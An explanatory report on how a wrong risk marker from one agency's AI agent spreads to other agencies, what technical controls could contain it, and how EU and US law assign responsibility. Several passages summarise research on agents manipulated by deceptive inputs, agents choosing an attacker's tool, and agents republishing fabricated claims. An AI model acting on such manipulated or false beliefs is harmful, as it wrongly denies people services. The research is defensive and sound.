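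Deleting the label doesn't undo conclusions that agents drew from it. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have built truth maintenance systems, which store the reasons for each conclusion and reconsider it when a reason disappears. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines whether language models revise their conclusions in the same situation. An agency would be safer not to rely on the model to do so, and could instead remove the label from the agent's memory and run the decision again. Even then, other agents may keep repeating the claim. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how honest agents can remember a fabricated claim and republish it after the agents that invented it have withdrawn.

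Inside one organisation, engineers can save a system's state at intervals and roll it back after an error, but a rollback cannot recover a flat that has gone to another tenant. Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period before a commitment between organisations becomes final. The housing agency could tell the woman why it intends to pass her over, then wait ten days before making the decision final, though this would leave the flat empty or delay the next applicant.

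### Testing together and pausing automatically

No single agency can test a label's whole route. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared test environment in which each organisation runs its real agents on invented cases. The agencies could plant false labels and record which ones lead to a refusal, how far they spread and whether a recall reaches every copy. An agency whose partners won't take part can build imitations of their agents, but the results will depend on its guesses about how those agents work.

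Such tests need many cases. If the agencies plant 100 false labels and catch them all, the true miss rate could still be 3%, because at that rate they would catch all 100 about one time in twenty. The agencies would also have to repeat the tests whenever one of them changed its model or rules.

An automatic pause, or circuit breaker, limits the damage from errors that the tests did not reveal. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices fall too fast. The benefits agency could stop sending labels if the number it sent each day doubled, which might happen in a month when many employers paid out overdue holiday. The pause should stop only the labels, because stopping benefit payments as well would hurt the people it is meant to protect.

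A lower threshold for pausing lets fewer errors through but causes more needless interruptions. A single misread payslip would never trigger a pause. A pause also works only if managers regard a surge as a warning, but the department behind Robodebt had planned for its surge in discrepancies.

### Recording why an agent changed its mind

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by University of Liverpool researchers, proposes a control that works inside the receiving agent. It uses "belief" as an engineering term for a claim that an agent stores and acts on. For each belief, the agent would record how strongly it holds the claim, how uncertain it is, what the evidence is, how reliable the source is and how open the claim is to manipulation. Software would block large changes to beliefs when there was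 little evidence for the change.

The proposal also deals with false consensus. When other agents agree on a claim, the software multiplies their influence by a number between 0 and 1. The number falls if their sources are not independent, their evidence is weak, they seem to be coordinating or they all belong to one cluster. In the police agent's case, the number should be close to 0, because the housing agency's marker is a copy. But the software can detect this only if the marker arrives with a record of its origin.

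In 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, a prototype reduced unsafe responses from 68% to 8%. It wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 other cases, it reduced the rate at which agents chose an attacker's tool from 6.5% to zero. Both tests involved deliberate manipulation. An accidental misreading would be harder to stop, because the benefits agency is a reliable source and the payslip is genuine.

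Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layer could add errors and block legitimate claims. They also warn that estimating how easily users' beliefs can be swayed would threaten their mental privacy. An agency that wanted only to track evidence about a payment could leave out that estimate.

### Problems that no agency can solve alone

Several controls depend on things that do not yet exist. Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of identities for AI agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates. Suppliers may also adopt incompatible standards, in which case two agencies could not combine their logs without replacing software. No single operator can halt an error that spreads through several platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that tried would have legal protection.

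Organisations also lack a safe way to tell one another about the small failures that incident databases miss. The benefits agency might fix its agent without telling the three other agencies that use the same model for the same task.

Almost none of these controls has evidence from separately governed agencies. The hospital studies concern people rather than AI agents, EnviSmart belongs to one university, and the tests of provenance, identity checks and belief records took place in laboratories or simulations. None measured how many false labels from one organisation led another to refuse someone a service. Agencies that already share risk markers could find out without waiting for new standards. They could send the fuller record to a random half of housing offices and the bare label to the rest, then compare how many applicants each group wrongly delayed and how long it took to correct the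 mistakes.

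## Who answers in law when the error came from another organisation

To put things right, the woman in the payslip case has to find out who made the decision and what information they used. She then has to get every copy of the marker corrected, and she may want compensation. EU law helps with each step, but lawmakers and judges developed most of it with databases and credit scores in mind, so how it applies to a chain of AI agents is largely open to interpretation.

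### Who made the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, each can claim that the other made the decision.

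The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with this problem in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's ability to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but said the exact factors and their weights were trade secrets and that its customers made the actual decisions.

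The CJEU ruled that calculating a score can be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the result. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was too low. The CJEU wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not because it lacked the information. As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the GDPR's duties therefore fall on the company that produces the score as well as on the lender.

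The benefits agency is in a similar position to SCHUFA if the housing agent moves every marked application out of the fast queue. The benefits agent assessed the woman's finances automatically, the housing agent relied on the result, and losing a flat is probably a significant effect. The benefits agency would then need a law that authorises the marker and gives her at least the right to have a person review it, to state her case and to challenge the result.

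This reasoning becomes less certain further along the chain. Whether the marker counts as a decision depends on how recipients use it, which the benefits agency may not know. It could be a decision when one housing office treats it as decisive, but not when another treats it as one of ten factors. The housing agency's own register contains only a copy of the marker, and the court did not consider organisations that pass on a score they did not calculate. If the police act because two registers agree, either entry alone may not be decisive. If a police analyst genuinely assesses the evidence, the decision is also not solely automated. A separate directive governs automated decisions by the police, and the SCHUFA case did not concern it.

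### What the agencies have to tell her

Under the GDPR, the woman can ask each agency what data it holds about her, where it got the data and who received it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU ruled that people are generally entitled to the names of the actual recipients, not just a description such as "public bodies". The housing agency's answer should therefore lead her to the benefits agency.

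She can also ask for an explanation of an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would allow her to understand and challenge the decision. The explanation had to show which of her data Dun & Bradstreet used and how different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

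A good explanation from the benefits agency would state that its agent had counted 2,400 euros as a regular monthly wage and would not have marked her file for a one-off payment. She would see the mistake at once. The housing agency could explain only that she would have stayed in the fast queue without the marker, from which she could learn where to go next but not what went wrong.

To check whether the missing label made the difference, the benefits agency could rerun its agent with the payment labelled as holiday pay. The agencies should not rely only on asking their agents for reasons, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer. Models can give different answers to the same question, so the agency would have to run both versions of the payslip repeatedly. If the marker appeared in 19 of 20 runs with the original payslip and in only 1 of 20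 with the new label, the agency could be fairly confident that the missing label had made the difference. To run this test, it must have kept the payslip and still have access to the same version of the model.

These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know that a marker exists. An organisation that obtains personal data from elsewhere normally has to inform the person within a month, unless a law expressly requires or permits the transfer with suitable safeguards. Public agencies often exchange data under such laws, as they did with the Dutch system SyRI.

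### Who has to correct the copies

The woman can require the benefits agency to correct inaccurate data without undue delay. The agency must then notify every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. She can also have the agency restrict its use of the marker while it checks a disputed fact, and it must tell recipients about that too. An early warning to the housing agency may help someone waiting for a flat more than a correction months later.

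The benefits agency might argue that "high risk" is an assessment and so cannot be inaccurate in the way a date of birth can. She would have a stronger case if she challenged the misread payment that led to it.

A correction has to reach every organisation that holds the error. The benefits agency notifies the housing agency, which has its own duty to keep accurate records and should notify anyone it gave the data to. If the woman proves the mistake to the housing agency first, that agency also needs to tell the benefits agency. A 2022 CJEU ruling may help here. It held that a telephone directory publisher could have to pass on a subscriber's withdrawal of consent both to the phone company that had supplied the data and to the other directories that had received them. That case was about consent, but the same reasoning could apply to an error.

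The police may never receive the correction. The GDPR's definition of a "recipient" excludes public authorities that obtain data for a particular inquiry under the law. The analyst searched both registers for a fraud inquiry, so the duty to notify recipients may not cover the police.

The police's own records come under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which in some ways has better rules for handoffs than the GDPR. As far as possible, police must distinguish facts from personal assessments and check data before they send them. They must also add information that helps the receiving authority judge how accurate, complete and reliable the data are. If they discover they sent incorrect data, they must tell the recipient without delay.

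However, these rules on sending data do not require a benefits agency to add the same information to a marker that the police collect from its register. The police can also refuse to tell a person what data they hold about her if disclosure would harm an investigation. She can then ask the data protection authority to check the file, but the authority may tell her only that it has done so.

### Welfare and policing under the EU AI Act

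The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, which develop an AI system, or have one developed, and sell or use it under their own name, and on deployers, which use it. The strictest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or reclaim them. The Act's introduction mentions housing assistance, so the list probably covers the housing agent as well as the benefits agent. The list also includes police tools that profile people during criminal investigations or assess the reliability of evidence.

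Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also ensure that input data are relevant and representative, but only as far as they control the data. The housing agency does not control the benefits agency's list, so this duty may not require it to question a marker.

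The Act also mentions feedback loops, but its specific rule concerns systems that continue to learn after release. If the benefits agent's model stays the same and only the records around it change, the rule does not cover the loop between the marker and the police inquiry.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating this as a general pause, since other parts of the Act already apply.

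| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring and predicting crime solely from a person's profile |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as welfare and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

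A benefits agent that went into service in 2026 could therefore operate until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless someone significantly changed its design after those requirements took effect.

The ban on social scoring could apply sooner. It covers evaluating people over time by their behaviour or characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or disproportionately badly in any setting. The general rating in Darius and colleagues' welfare scenario might fall under the ban, but a marker based on one payslip is hardly an evaluation over time.

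The Act also regulates relations between organisations, which it treats mainly as a supply chain. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended articles. The provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies its model, tools or services must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. It is doubtful whether a benefits agency that shares a list of markers counts as such a supplier. Each member state also decides how far it can fine its own public authorities.

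Another amendment makes it easier to look for bias, but only within one organisation. Agencies may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Two agencies that each test their own agent therefore could not pool these data to find out whether the same group fares worse at both.

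Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company that developed both the agent and its underlying model generally reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A company that built its agent on someone else's model reports to a national authority. The providers of the benefits agent and the housing agent could therefore report to different offices, and neither would have to tell the other agencies that hold the marker. More likely, neither would file a report, because each would see only that its agent had finished its task.

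### Why "systemic risk" does not cover a network of agents

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the model's reach or its possible harm to, for example, public safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate other models. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

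One practical reason to focus on models is that a few companies develop the most powerful ones, while thousands of organisations build on them, so one developer's fix can remove a fault from many products at once. A regulator can also measure the computing power used in training more easily than it can map every connection between agencies.

But the harm in the payslip case comes from the connections between the agents. If the agencies and the police each use a small model below the threshold, the rules on systemic risk apply to none of them, even if the three agents together wrongly mark everyone in the country who receives back pay. If they all use the same powerful model, its developer has to assess systemic risks, but misreading a payslip is not a danger specific to exceptional capabilities, and the developer cannot see how the registers copy from one another. Nobody is the provider of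 the network as a whole, so nobody has to test it, monitor it or report its failures.

### Who pays

Someone who suffers harm because an organisation broke the GDPR can claim compensation, including for distress. She has to prove the damage, but the CJEU has ruled that it need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. If several organisations are responsible for harm from the same data processing, she can claim the full amount from any of them. That organisation can then recover the others' shares.

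The agencies could dispute whether they took part in the same processing. In a 2019 case about a website with a Facebook "Like" button, the CJEU held the website's operator jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending that data to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did afterwards. By the same logic, the benefits agency might share responsibility for sending the marker but not for the housing agency's decision to move the application. The woman would then have to show what each agency did wrong and what harm that wrong caused.

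Claims against the software's maker are harder. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and can make several companies liable for the same damage. But it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover the loss of a flat to another tenant. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

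### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to set limits on an agent's actions before deploying it, require human approval at important points and agree on responsibilities with outside suppliers. It deals with agents more directly than the EU's AI Act does, but it is voluntary and gives an injured person no new right to sue.

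The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative in February 2026 to promote industry standards for agents, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. These could help an investigator establish whose agent sent a marker, but not who should pay for the consequences.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would require companies to report incidents and allow states to adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety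 Legislation*, 2026).

The woman never used the benefits agency's model, so she would be a third party. If a court treated the misreading as an unintended action by the model, she could sue its developer without working out which agency was most at fault. But the developer would have a reasonable defence, because it did not decide to send the label without the payslip or to let the label delay housing applications. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

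*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would override state AI laws, whereas the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place.

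None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. Failures involving several agents have still influenced the debate. In a coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents". Their demands, including binding standards and independent audits, concern advanced models rather than the handoffs between organisations that use them.

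### Options for closing the gaps

**Joint liability** would let an injured person claim full compensation from any organisation in the chain. She would not have to reconstruct what happened inside three agencies, and they could divide the cost among themselves. But a small housing office might have to pay for a mistake it could not see, or might stop accepting useful warnings to avoid that risk.

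How the agencies divide compensation also affects whether they prevent errors. Suppose one marker in 100 is false and each false marker costs someone 3,000 euros, an average of 30 euros per marker. A 20-euro phone call to the employer would catch the error. A benefits agency that bore the full cost would save money by calling. If it split the cost equally with the housing agency and the police, it would expect to pay only 10 euros per marker and might not call. Shares should therefore reflect who could most easily have prevented the error. Even with full liability, the agency would have no financial reason to call if only one wrongly marked person in five claimed, because its expected cost would fall to 6 euros per marker.

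**A lead organisation** would give her one place to complain. It would trace the marker, tell every holder to suspend it and report back to her. Agencies could appoint one in a data-sharing agreement without a new law, so this is probably the quickest improvement. The lead would need authority to inspect the others' records and order corrections. The benefits agency knows the most about the marker, but it would be investigating its own mistake, so an independent complaints body might be a better choice. This option wouldn't work for agents that meet on the open web, because their organisations have no agreement in which to name a lead.

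**Mandatory incident sharing** would require an agency that found a serious or repeated error to warn its partners and others that use the same system. The benefits agency's discovery about lump sums could then prevent the same mistake elsewhere. The drawbacks are the cost of reporting, the privacy risks and the likelihood of many trivial reports. Organisations may also hide mistakes if a report can lead to a lawsuit. One solution comes from American aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI scheme could protect reports similarly without weakening an injured person's right to compensation.

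**A supervisor for shared infrastructure** would oversee the registers, identity services and message systems that connect agents. It could see patterns that no single agency can, test whether corrections reach every copy and order a halt. Finance has a precedent, as EU authorities have since 2025 directly overseen technology suppliers critical to banks. However, much of the infrastructure for agents does not exist yet, and early rules might lock in a poor design. A supervisor with access to every message would also hold a lot of sensitive information. It could still miss the handoff in the payslip case if the benefits agency sent its list to the housing agency as a file.
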